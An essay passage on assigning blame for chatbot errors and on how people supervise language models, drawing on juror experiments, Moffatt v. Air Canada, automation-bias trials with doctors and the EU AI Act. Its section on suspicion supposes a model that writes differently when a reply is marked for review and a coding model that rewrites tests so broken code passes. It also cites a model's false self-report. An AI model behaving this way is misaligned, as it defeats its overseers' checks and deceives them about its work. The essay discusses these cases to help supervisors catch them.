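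Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, had about 320 people read either that an artist had used an AI as a tool or that the AI was itself an artist. Those who read that the AI was an artist held it more responsible and the human artist less so. They also held the technologist who had created the learning algorithm more responsible. When they divided money among the humans, they likewise assigned less to the artist and more to the technologist, whether it was a reward for a successful sale or a fine for breaching copyright.

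If this result carries over to chatbots, treating a model as an agent could lead people to blame the user less and the developer, whose role resembles the technologist's, more. That would be the opposite of what Petersen and Almor fear. But people may assign responsibility for a death differently than for a portrait.

### When the blame has to go somewhere

In the most recent of these experiments, Nguyen and colleagues had 199 Americans act as jurors in cases involving generative AI. In one, an AI system deleted a business's data. In another, an editor gave an author's unpublished manuscript to an AI system, which leaked it. Each participant judged two cases and divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI, and the AI itself. About 36% put some fault on the AI in at least one case. The researchers then told everyone that an AI system can't bear legal fault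 and asked them to divide the fault again.

Three jurors in the manuscript case began with identical answers and did quite different things with the AI's 15%:

| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three jurors at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Juror A, afterwards | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Juror B, afterwards | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Juror C, afterwards | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

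Juror A gave the AI's whole share to the company. Juror B divided each of the other parties' shares by 0.85, which kept them in their original proportions. Juror C gave the company a smaller share than it had at the start. If the author had lost $100,000 and the court reduced the award by the author's own share of the fault, the author would receive $90,000 under Juror A's verdict and $75,000 under Juror C's.

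In 73% of the verdicts that had blamed the AI, some of its share moved to the victim or the user, though this includes jurors like B, who simply rescaled the remaining shares. In 27%, the victim or user ended up with more than rescaling would explain. Moving fault to the user was sometimes reasonable, because the researchers wrote two of the four cases so that the company contributed nothing to the harm. Even so, people who blame an AI don't reliably transfer that blame to its owner when they learn that the AI can't pay.

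The study provides little evidence that these jurors blamed the AI because they thought it had a mind. The fault they assigned to the AI correlated at most weakly with how much agency (ρ = 0.12) or experience (ρ = 0.11) they attributed to the AI systems they used in daily life, and either correlation could be zero. However, they might have thought differently about the system in the case.

Some participants blame users for trusting a machine at all. In *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025), many asked why the person in the story had not walked away from the chatbot or switched to another one. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) asked participants about manipulative behaviour by models, and a large portion blamed the company. But when a model concealed its reasoning, 13 blamed the model, 11 the company and 2 the user. When a model flattered excessively, 6 blamed the user.

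### The nearest human

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) studied a similar pattern in several well-known failures of automated systems and in how the press reported them. She argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can absorb the moral and legal blame and so protect the technology's reputation, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A newspaper column, also called *Moral crumple zones*, gives as examples the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of a crashed Air France plane and the safety driver in a self-driving Uber car.

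These case studies show that operators can absorb blame, but not how often they do. Carro and Lagnado's readers, for instance, did not single out for blame the user who had only asked for money. A user who asks a machine for something harmless may seem less guilty than an operator whose job was to watch it.

It is also important to ask how much the operator could really have done. Nadia had three minutes to spare and the invoices to hand, so her client would have good reason to blame her. Imagine instead a clerk whose employer requires her to approve 100 such letters an hour. She has 36 seconds for each, and a proper check takes five times as long. She is just as close to the error as Nadia was, but most of the blame belongs to whoever set the quota. (How much control operators feel they have is a separate matter.)

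### The responsibility gap

Elish was concerned that the wrong person may take the blame. The philosopher Andreas Matthias had argued earlier, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), that there may be nobody who can fairly be blamed. We normally hold a machine's manufacturer or operator responsible for what it does, but Matthias thinks this is fair only if they can predict its behaviour. Nobody can fully predict a machine that continues to learn after it leaves the factory, so nobody can fairly be held responsible for everything it does. He concludes that society must either stop using such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept that nobody will be responsible for some of the harm they cause.

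Defenders of human responsibility can reply that Matthias requires too much foresight. A chatbot company can predict that its program will generate some false sentences, even if it can't predict which ones. It still chooses how thoroughly to test the program, where to offer it and what to tell users. Carro and Lagnado's readers seem to have reasoned this way, since they held the developer responsible for skipping tests that might have revealed the danger.

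This reply works best when somebody was careless. If a company tested its model thoroughly, warned its users and watched for problems, and the model still caused a harm nobody had imagined, there may be no one to blame. Matthias would call this a responsibility gap, although people already accept that some accidents are nobody's fault.

The law can still make someone pay in such cases. Under strict product liability, a manufacturer owes compensation for harm from a defective product even if it was not negligent. The European Union's new product liability rules treat software, including AI systems, as a product, and apply to products released from 9 December 2026. Nguyen and colleagues trace one rationale, which is unrelated to blame, to a Californian judge who wrote in 1944 that a manufacturer can insure against the risk and spread the cost among its customers.

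Treating an AI system as an agent does not necessarily help its owner in court. An employer is usually liable for an employee's mistakes at work, even if the employee acted freely. In a Pennsylvania case that Nguyen and colleagues describe, a jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer. The court added the two shares, and the total of 64% passed the state's 60% threshold for making the employer liable for the whole award. If courts treated chatbots like employees, a company could not escape liability by saying that its chatbot had acted on its own.

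### Could the model itself be responsible?

The gap would close if the machine could take the blame. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that language models can't, in roughly these steps:

1. Only an agent that can commit itself to its actions can be morally responsible for them.
2. Such an agent must have thoughts that mean something to the agent itself, and must be able to regard its actions as its own.
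3. An agent like this has the kind of free will that moral responsibility requires.
4. Language models have neither of these capacities.
5. Therefore, language models cannot be morally responsible.

Keshet illustrates the second step with a thermometer that reads 22°C. The reading is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way, and when the reading is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned but has not made a mistake. Keshet thinks the same is true of a model's text. The program usually draws each next word partly at random from the likely ones, but this is no more a choice than a roll of dice.

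Keshet answers four objections. The first is that a model may count as an agent if the intentional stance predicts its behaviour well. Keshet replies that successful prediction doesn't show that the attributed beliefs mean anything to the model. A functionalist, who defines mental states by what they do, might say that a model organised in the right way has real beliefs. Keshet answers that behaving like a responsible agent doesn't establish that the model owns its outputs.

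Compatibilists hold that people can be free even if earlier events determine their choices, as long as they respond to reasons. Keshet accepts this but denies that models recognise reasons as reasons. The last objection is that models produce sophisticated moral arguments. Keshet replies that a model may produce an argument for keeping promises in one conversation and for breaking them in the next, without treating either view as binding.

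People contradict themselves about promises too. They are supposed to differ from models because they can notice the conflict and take a side, but a model will also produce a reconciliation if a user points out the conflict. Keshet would call that a simulation. It is then hard to see what a model could do that would count as evidence of commitment, so the argument depends on the claim that there is a fact, beyond its behavior, about what the model's states mean to the model itself. A realist about belief may accept this claim, but a follower of Dennett will not.

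A more practical argument, from the online discussion *Does AI reasoning imply responsibility?*, avoids this dispute. The discussion begins by observing that until recently, anything that could give reasons for its actions could also answer for them. Language models may be able to do the first without the second. One reply points out that a model can't make amends or suffer a penalty, and has no continuing existence as one coherent thing. If Nadia's client blamed the chatbot, he could not make it pay the £400 or get it to promise to be more careful. He therefore has a good reason to complain to someone else, whatever he thinks about machine minds, though this argument could weaken if developers gave models lasting memories and control over money.

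### Apologies with nobody behind them

Chatbots promise to be more careful, and they often apologise. When a user told Microsoft's Copilot that one of its answers had cost them $130, Copilot replied that it was "really sorry to hear that" and wanted to "help make things right". Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025) argue in *Chatbot apologies* that such apologies are empty.

Magnus and colleagues begin with the philosopher Nick Smith's account of the most serious kind of apology, in which the person apologising accepts responsibility for the wrong, regrets it, and promises to put things right and not do it again. A bank's recorded message apologising for keeping callers on hold is at the other extreme. Magnus and colleagues put chatbots' apologies in the same category as the recording. Chatbots often apologise because a user has complained, whether or not there was anything to apologise for,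 and a later improvement in their answers would not show a change of heart.

These apologies are hard to defend as harmless make-believe, because pretending that a chatbot is sorry gives users no information about the world and only adds to the fiction about the chatbot. We also pretend that a chatbot makes statements, but this is useful because the statements direct us to facts we can check. Magnus and colleagues compare it to finding a star by looking above Orion's belt, which doesn't require believing in a hunter in the sky.

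They make an exception for a chatbot that apologises more strongly for more serious mistakes and doesn't apologise when it has made none, because its apologies would at least carry information. Nadia could have learned from such an apology how serious her chatbot's earlier mistake was and whether to expect more like it.

An empty apology from a chatbot may also suggest the wrong culprit, because "I'm sorry" implies that the chatbot is at fault. But many participants in *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) distinguished between the code, the programmer and the company when they considered who was at fault. Unlike its chatbot, a company can admit the error, correct the program and pay for the damage.

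### The Air Canada chatbot

The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) concerns Jake Moffatt, who asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares after his grandmother died in November 2022. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the discount within 90 days of the date of the ticket. Its reply included a link to a page with the correct policy, which did not allow the discount after travel. Moffatt bought two flights, applied within a week, and learned that he was not eligible. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot, but the airline refused the refund.

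Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that this argument in effect treated the chatbot as "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called it a remarkable submission. The phrase is Rivers's interpretation of an argument that the airline had not explained, though commentators often attribute the idea to the airline, as the law firm McMillan's *A Word of Caution* does.

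Rivers answered that the chatbot was part of the website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether a page or a chatbot supplied it. He found that Air Canada had not taken the reasonable care the law required to make its information accurate. He also found that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot, since customers should not have to check one part of a website against another. He ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

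Rivers could decide all this without asking what the chatbot believed or intended. If he had thought of it as an agent, he could have reached the same result by treating it as an employee. Air Canada's argument depended on the stranger idea of an agent that spoke for the company but for which the company was not responsible.

The decision also differs from ordinary intuitions about the user's responsibility. The students in Petersen and Almor's study rated the responsibility of patients who followed Dr. A.I.'s advice at an average of 43 out of 100, only slightly below the AI's. But Rivers did not reduce Moffatt's damages for trusting the chatbot, though following a dangerous home cure is more reckless than believing an airline about its own refunds.

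This was a small claim, and an employee represented the airline. The law firm Lenczner Slaght (2024) notes that apparently neither side gave evidence about what kind of program the chatbot was or who had designed it. The case therefore shows clearly how a tribunal can reject the argument, but it is little help with harder cases, such as when a company has tested its model carefully or a user has ignored a warning.

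### The wording of laws

Legislators can prevent some of these arguments by naming the responsible parties in advance. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) objects to laws and policies in which AI systems "make" decisions. Such wording confuses a system's output with a person's decision to act on it. If a system scores a job applicant 41 out of 100, the employer still chose the pass mark and decided to reject applicants below it.

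Brookings recommends describing what systems do with verbs such as "classify", "score" and "rank", and reserving "decide" for people and institutions. A law that now reads "AI verifies identity" could instead specify which contractor runs a face-matching program, who developed it, what data they used and how close a match must be.

The experiments on wording offer little evidence that this proposal would change whom the public blames. The case for using it in legislation is stronger, because an official who enforces a law has to know whom to inspect or fine, regardless of how readers picture the machine. For example, Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions divides fault for certain discrimination claims between developers and deployers according to how much each contributed.

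Removing human verbs does not by itself show who is responsible. In Petersen and Almor's instrument version, a dangerous recommendation "was generated by" Dr. A.I. This wording avoids treating the program as an agent, but it doesn't mention who tested the program or chose to release it. A law written this way could avoid anthropomorphism and still leave a victim not knowing whom to sue.

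## How does the pull affect people who supervise language models?

A law that names the people responsible for a model does little good if those people can't tell when the model has gone wrong. Many of them are ordinary employees with other work to do. A clerk in a furniture shop reads some of the replies an AI assistant writes to customers, a doctor signs a note a model has drafted, and a programmer approves code a model has written. Each supervises a model, because each can correct, override or stop it.

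The pull could weaken their supervision in at least three ways. They might judge a model's character from a few good exchanges, as they would judge a new colleague's. They might accept its explanation of its reasons without checking it. They might also feel that the model is in charge of the work and watch it less closely. But people also supervise alarms and autopilots badly, even though few think of an alarm as a colleague, so any effect of the pull would add to an existing problem.

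### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output over one's own judgement or other evidence, or to miss problems the machine doesn't flag. Researchers first described it in aviation. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it. The clerk makes an error of commission if she approves a refund that the assistant offers against the shop's policy. She makes an error of omission if she skips a faulty reply because another program, which highlights risky replies, didn't highlight it.

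Neither error requires the intentional stance. A driver may change lanes without looking because the blind-spot warning light is off, and he need not think that the light believes anything. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) reports that psychologists mainly understand the bias as misplaced attention. Its suspected causes include tiredness, workload, poor training and the way a screen presents information. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, adds that people defer to a machine more when its output is harder to check. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites Bainbridge's observation that automation leaves people with the tasks that suit them least, which are monitoring a system that usually works and stepping in when it fails in unfamiliar ways.

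The bias can be large even without any conversation. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. For each mammogram, they saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. The suggestion was only a category on the scale, with no apology, no "I" and no reasons, though some radiologists may still have thought of the product as intelligent.

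A language model might make the bias worse because its fluent, confident wording can suggest more certainty than the output deserves. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible but found no study that tested it directly. Even if the wording has this effect, the intentional stance may not be the reason. *Flow-by-Flow* notes that people tend to judge text as true when it is easy to process, and they might do the same with an unsigned leaflet.

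To measure the pull's effect, researchers could give two groups of supervisors the same advice with the same reasons. One group would get it from a chatbot that writes like a colleague, and the other would read it in an impersonal report. The researchers would then count the errors each group let through. Jones and colleagues compared conversations to one-line hints, but they did not keep the reasons the same.

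### Doctors who check a model's work

Several recent experiments have tested how well doctors catch a model's mistakes. The PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises one by Biro and colleagues (2025). Twenty primary care doctors read 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply that they could edit before "sending". Four of the drafts contained errors. On average, the doctors missed two-thirds of these, and only one doctor addressed all four. Yet 90% of the doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy. They reviewed only AI drafts, so the study does not show whether they would have caught more errors in drafts by a human assistant.

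In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. Those doctors averaged 73% for the quality of their reasoning, compared with 85% for the doctors with error-free recommendations.

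The researchers attribute this gap to automation bias. However, the second group had correct advice on all six cases, so part of the gap may come from help that the first group never received. No group worked without advice, so the Pakistani trial does not show how much of its 12-point gap came from wrong advice lowering accuracy. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals that did include a baseline without advice, and wrong advice lowered accuracy below it.

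*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a remedy in a later trial. In it, 72 doctors with AI training judged six cases, again with planted errors in three of ChatGPT's recommendations. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, beside each recommendation, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. The researchers derived the rating from three models of different families. The doctors who saw these signals scored 7.6 points higher than those who didn't (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

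The lights showed doctors which recommendations deserved a second look, but did nothing to make ChatGPT seem less like an agent. Nadia had no such signal when she sent her letter. The lights also gave doctors another machine to rely on. If all three models miss the same error, a wrong recommendation gets a green light, and a doctor who trusts the light makes an error of omission.

Other trials are more encouraging. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* tested a medical model called AMIE. General cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations (invented details) in 6.5% of its responses, but cardiologists who supervised it usually spotted them, and the combination led to fewer errors overall. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, some doctors received a chatbot's assessment before seeing a patient. A statistical classifier could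 hardly tell their notes from those of doctors who had not received one, and the researchers conclude that doctors were not simply adopting what the chatbot wrote. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because a doctor who copied a correct assessment might have written much the same notes without it. The comparison also did not separately examine the cases where the chatbot was wrong.

The task may explain part of the difference. A cardiologist assessing a complex case has to form her own view of it, whereas a doctor clearing her inbox can send any draft that reads well. Neither kind of trial shows whether doctors who thought of the model as an agent missed more errors than those who did not.

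### Judging character from a few good exchanges

People reasonably generalise from a new colleague's early work. If he answers ten customers carefully, he is probably a careful person and will tend to stay careful when the subject changes. Suppose the clerk reads ten of the assistant's replies about delivery times, all polite and correct. If she concludes that the assistant is careful, she will expect it to handle refunds well too. But models can do worse at rarer tasks, so good replies about delivery are weak evidence that the assistant will correctly answer a question about the warranty on a discontinued sofa.

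Ten replies are also a very small sample. A system that gets one reply in four wrong will produce ten good ones in a row about 6% of the time (0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.056).

The mammogram study provides the closest evidence on early impressions. The researchers made the system's first ten suggestions correct to establish its credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. All the radiologists saw those first ten suggestions, so nobody knows whether they would have been more careful without them. The students studied by Jones and colleagues relied heavily on a model from the first conversation, before it had any record.

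The study shows that experts can keep following an initially accurate source after it begins to make mistakes. They may do so because they have judged its character, but that is only a conjecture. Someone who has taken ten correct readings from a thermometer will also expect the eleventh to be correct, without judging the thermometer's character.

### Taking a model's reasons as testimony

Accepting something as testimony means believing it because somebody said it. Suppose the programmer asks a coding model why it deleted a check from the shop's payment code, and gets the reply that the check was redundant because another function already rejects negative amounts. She might reasonably accept this explanation from a human colleague, because he would probably remember why he had deleted the check and would not want her to catch him inventing a reason.

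The programmer can verify the model's claim that another function rejects negative amounts by reading that function. But nothing in the code can confirm that this was why the model deleted the check. A model's reports about itself can be plainly false, as when Claudius, the AI shopkeeper, generated a promise to deliver goods while wearing a blue blazer. People also misreport their own reasons, but the programmer knows much less about when to expect a false explanation from a model than from a person.

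She seldom needs to know the model's reasons. Whether the deletion is safe depends on whether the other function rejects negative amounts, not on why the model deleted the check. The reasons matter when she wants to predict whether the model will delete similar checks elsewhere, and she can test the reason it gave with a small experiment. In a copy of the code, she restores the check, removes the other function and gives the model the same task again. If the model still deletes the check, the reason it gave probably didn't cause the first deletion.

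Research on explanations supports some of this caution. *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when they make checking the machine's output easy compared with doing the task alone. By that standard, the programmer benefits from an explanation that names the function she should open, and may be worse off with one that only sounds sensible. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that showing doctors the rationale for a recommendation sometimes increases their trust in wrong ones. However, those rationales could be visual as well as written, and a visual one, such as a highlighted patch on a scan, is not much like testimony. The experiments therefore show that explanations can mislead supervisors, but not that this happens because supervisors think of the explanation as a speaker's word.

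Questioning a model can still be useful. When cardiologists asked AMIE about a hallucination, it corrected itself. But a model that retracts a statement whenever someone doubts it will retract correct statements as readily as false ones. A supervisor can check for this by also questioning a few statements she knows to be true.

### Feeling less in control

Psychologists use "sense of agency" to mean a person's feeling that she causes and controls her own actions and their effects. This feeling is separate from the agency that people attribute to a model. Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian (2022), in *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, review research on how automation affects the sense of agency. In one study, people in a flight simulator had to avoid a conflict, with varying amounts of help from an autopilot. The more the autopilot did, the less they felt that they had caused the manoeuvre.

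This could matter for supervision because people pay less attention to events they don't feel they control, and brain activity associated with monitoring errors is weaker when their sense of agency is low. In another study, drivers using cruise control took longer to brake in an emergency than those who controlled their own speed. More generally, people who only watch a task they used to do have difficulty noticing a failure, understanding it and taking over, which engineers call the out-of-the-loop problem. Pagliari and colleagues suggest that a reduced sense of agency may help explain this problem, but they describe the mechanisms as poorly understood.

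Automation does not always have this effect. In one difficult game, players moved a dot on a screen, and the dot responded after a delay. They felt more in control when a program ignored only their incorrect commands. Perhaps they judged their control partly by how well things turned out. If so, the programmer might feel in control of a coding model as long as its code works.

Autopilots and cruise control are poor evidence about the pull, because people can use either without thinking of it as an agent. A more relevant study found that people felt less agency when they ordered somebody else to act than when they acted themselves. A programmer who thinks of a coding model as somebody carrying out her instructions may feel similarly distant from the result. But she might feel just as distant from code produced by a simple script, and coercing a person is very different from typing a request.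 It is still a conjecture that an apparent agent reduces a supervisor's sense of agency more than any other machine would.

Feeling less involved does not reduce a supervisor's duties. In *Owning what one did not make*, Hong, Li and colleagues (2026) compare the supervisor to a manager who approves an email drafted by a secretary. The manager is responsible for sending it, whoever chose the words. The researchers hypothesise that people who feel less agency over a piece of work also feel less obliged to answer for it, and that this link is stronger when the system seems to be an agent. If they are right, a doctor who signs a note drafted by a model would be most at risk of not feeling responsible for it when the model seems most like a colleague.

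Pagliari and colleagues propose explaining a system's decisions to its operators, partly to restore their sense of control. They acknowledge that this sense can be an illusion, which raises ethical questions even if it keeps people engaged. An explanation that makes a doctor feel more in control may also increase her trust in a wrong recommendation.

### What European law asks of supervisors

The European Union's AI Act deals with supervision in Article 14. It applies to high-risk systems, a category that includes certain uses in education, asylum and criminal justice, as well as safety components of some regulated products. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

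- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act names and defines;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure.

For some systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though there are exceptions for areas such as policing and border control. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers, the organisations that use high-risk systems, must also assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

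The Act has been in force since August 2024, but these duties do not yet apply. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but legislators postponed them this year, partly because the technical standards were delayed. The European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline now gives 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses that the Act lists and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Even then, Article 14 will not cover many ordinary supervisors. The Commission estimated that only 5–15% of AI systems on the European market are high-risk, and a furniture shop's assistant is unlikely to be one of them.

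Laux and Ruschemeier believe that Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, but doubt that awareness of the bias will achieve much. A provider might simply add a notice saying that people tend to over-rely on machines. The provider also controls only some of the causes of over-reliance. It designs the screen, but the deployer sets the supervisor's workload, which affects how tired she gets. The duty would also be hard to enforce, because one wrong approval does not establish bias, and for many decisions nobody can say what an unbiased supervisor would have done. Laux and Ruschemeier would interpret the article as requiring measures that actually reduce over-reliance, and want the technical standards to refer to current research.

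The Pakistani trial gives some support to their doubts, because its doctors had spent 20 hours learning about AI and many still followed bad advice. But the trial had no untrained group for comparison, so the course may have helped. Awareness could also lead a supervisor to distrust the system so much that she rejects correct output, and Laux and Ruschemeier point out that this too can violate the rights of the person whose case she is deciding.

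Other critics argue that people cannot supply reliable oversight under present conditions, whatever they know about their own biases. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) observe that guidelines and on-screen messages tell users to "audit" or "double-check" a system's work, but that users have almost no tools for doing so. They also argue that extended use of automation erodes the skills supervisors need. A doctor who no longer writes her own notes, for example, may gradually become worse at spotting what a draft has left out.

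Volume is another obstacle. *Flow-by-Flow* argues that review exists in name only once reviewers persistently receive more material than they can handle. For the programmer, this may already be the main difficulty. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes Anthropic's prediction that human review will become the bottleneck if people can't review code as fast as its model Claude generates it. The paper predicts that the quantity of output will overwhelm supervisors long before models write anything too difficult for experts to understand, and it argues that approval without comprehension is meaningless.

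The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights reached a similar view in a September report, quoted by Crick (2026) in *Human rights in the loop*, which says that "the mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough". The committee wants reviewers who are informed and independent enough to form a view that is not simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that a reviewer needs permission and practical power to act on her judgement in the time available. For example, a clerk lacks both if she knows that a reply is wrong but needs a manager's signature to stop it.

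These arguments mean that lawmakers cannot assume human oversight will work just because somebody has the job title. It can work, as it did in the cardiology trial, but an organisation would have to measure how many errors its supervisors catch.

### One hundred replies out of a thousand

Suppose the furniture shop's assistant writes 1,000 replies a day, and 2% of them contain a fault such as a wrong refund deadline. The clerk reviews 100 replies, chosen at random, and notices half of the faults in what she reads. The number of faults she catches in a day is, on average,

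1,000 × 0.02 × 0.10 × 0.5 = 1.

Two of the 20 faulty replies reach the supervisor. She notices one, and customers receive the other 19. She reads 100 replies at three minutes each, which takes five hours of her day. Reading all 1,000 would take 50 hours.

If a clerk opens 100 of an assistant's replies a day, and each has a 1% chance of containing a fault that she notices, the chance that she notices none all day is about 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. After such a day, a clerk influenced by the pull might feel that the assistant has proved itself.

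To see what 100 clean reviews can really establish, assume first that she never misses a fault. If a share p of all replies is faulty, the chance that 100 random ones are all sound is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 3%. By the usual statistical convention, she can therefore exclude fault rates above 3%, but not 3% itself, which would mean 30 faulty replies a day. (A handy approximation is to divide 3 by the number of clean reviews.) If she misses some faults, a clean day excludes even less:

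| Share of faults she notices | Faults caught per day, on average | Fault rate that 100 clean reviews cannot exclude |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2 | 3.0% |
| Half | 1 | 5.9% |
| One-third, as the doctors did with drafted messages | 0.7 | 8.9% |

She can judge the system more reliably from a written record than from an impression. If she finds no faults for five days in a row, she has 500 clean reviews, which would rule out a fault rate above about 1.2% even if she notices only half of the faults. The record is valid only while the system and the questions stay much the same, so she should start a new one when the developer updates the model or the shop changes its refund policy.

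She would catch twice as many faults by reading twice as many replies, but only if she read them as carefully. If reading 200 replies in the same five hours lowered her rate of noticing faults from a half to a quarter, she would catch no more than before. To measure that rate, the shop would have to slip in some replies with known faults, as the researchers did with the doctors. It could also use a simple program to compare the refund deadlines in replies with the policy. If the program picked out 100 replies containing half of the day's faults, she would catch five a day by reading those. She should still read some others at random, because the program would miss the kinds of fault nobody thought to look for.

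### When suspicion helps

The example assumes that the replies the clerk doesn't read are like those she does. Random selection normally ensures this, but the assumption could fail if the model had information about which replies she would read. Suppose the shop's software marks replies for review before the assistant writes them, and the mark appears in the assistant's instructions. A supervisor who thinks of the model as an agent with aims is likely to ask whether it writes differently when the mark is there. She can remove the problem by choosing her sample after the assistant has written the replies and before the shop sends them.

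The intentional stance can thus make a supervisor more alert. It also helps the programmer when she tells a coding model to make failing tests pass. If she asks how a determined agent could do this, she will think of repairing the program, but also of rewriting the tests so that the broken program passes, and she will check the test files first. The design stance could lead her to the same suspicion if she knew that developers had rewarded the model for passing tests. But many programmers know little about how a model was trained, and imagining an agent with a goal gives them a quick way to find shortcuts the model might take.

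Similarly, Nadia's colleague supervised his chatbot well because he thought of it as eager to please and careless. The experimental evidence for this benefit is slight. In the country experiment, people who attributed more feeling to ChatGPT took a little less of its advice, but nobody measured whether they were better at rejecting wrong advice.

The effect depends heavily on the aims a supervisor attributes to the model. Someone who imagines a helpful expert will probably check less than someone who imagines an ambitious trainee, although both are taking the intentional stance. Suspicious supervisors can also waste time and miss errors. A clerk who is looking for a scheming assistant may spend an hour on an oddly worded reply and overlook a price that is wrong only because the shop's database is out of date. Attributing an aim to the model doesn't explain this error, and she would be more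 likely to find it by checking where the price came from.

### Choosing a stance for each question

Like the user of Dennett's chess computer, a supervisor can change stance to suit the question:

| Supervisor's question | Most useful stance | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| How will the assistant probably answer an ordinary complaint? | Intentional | Ask what a helpful employee who had read the policy would write |
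| How might a coding model meet the target without doing the job? | Intentional | List the shortcuts a determined agent could take, and inspect those places first |
| Which kinds of reply are likely to be faulty? | Design | Find out what the system can look up and what has changed since the last update, then test rare questions and odd wordings |
| Did the reason it gave really affect its answer? | Design | Change the facts that the reason mentions and run the task again |
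| Why have all replies stopped? | Physical | Check the power and the network connection |
| How many faulty replies went out today? | None | Review a random sample and keep count |

A supervisor can answer the last question without adopting any stance. Like the sailors forecasting a south-west wind, the supervisor can predict tomorrow's faults from a count of earlier ones, without assuming anything about what the assistant believes or how its developers built it.

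The pull is most likely to cause trouble when it leads a supervisor to answer one of the other questions with the intentional stance. "It's usually very careful" may fairly describe how the assistant writes to customers, but a supervisor can't learn from it how often the assistant is wrong. Whichever stance the clerk takes, she has to open the refund policy to check whether the refund deadline in a particular reply is correct.
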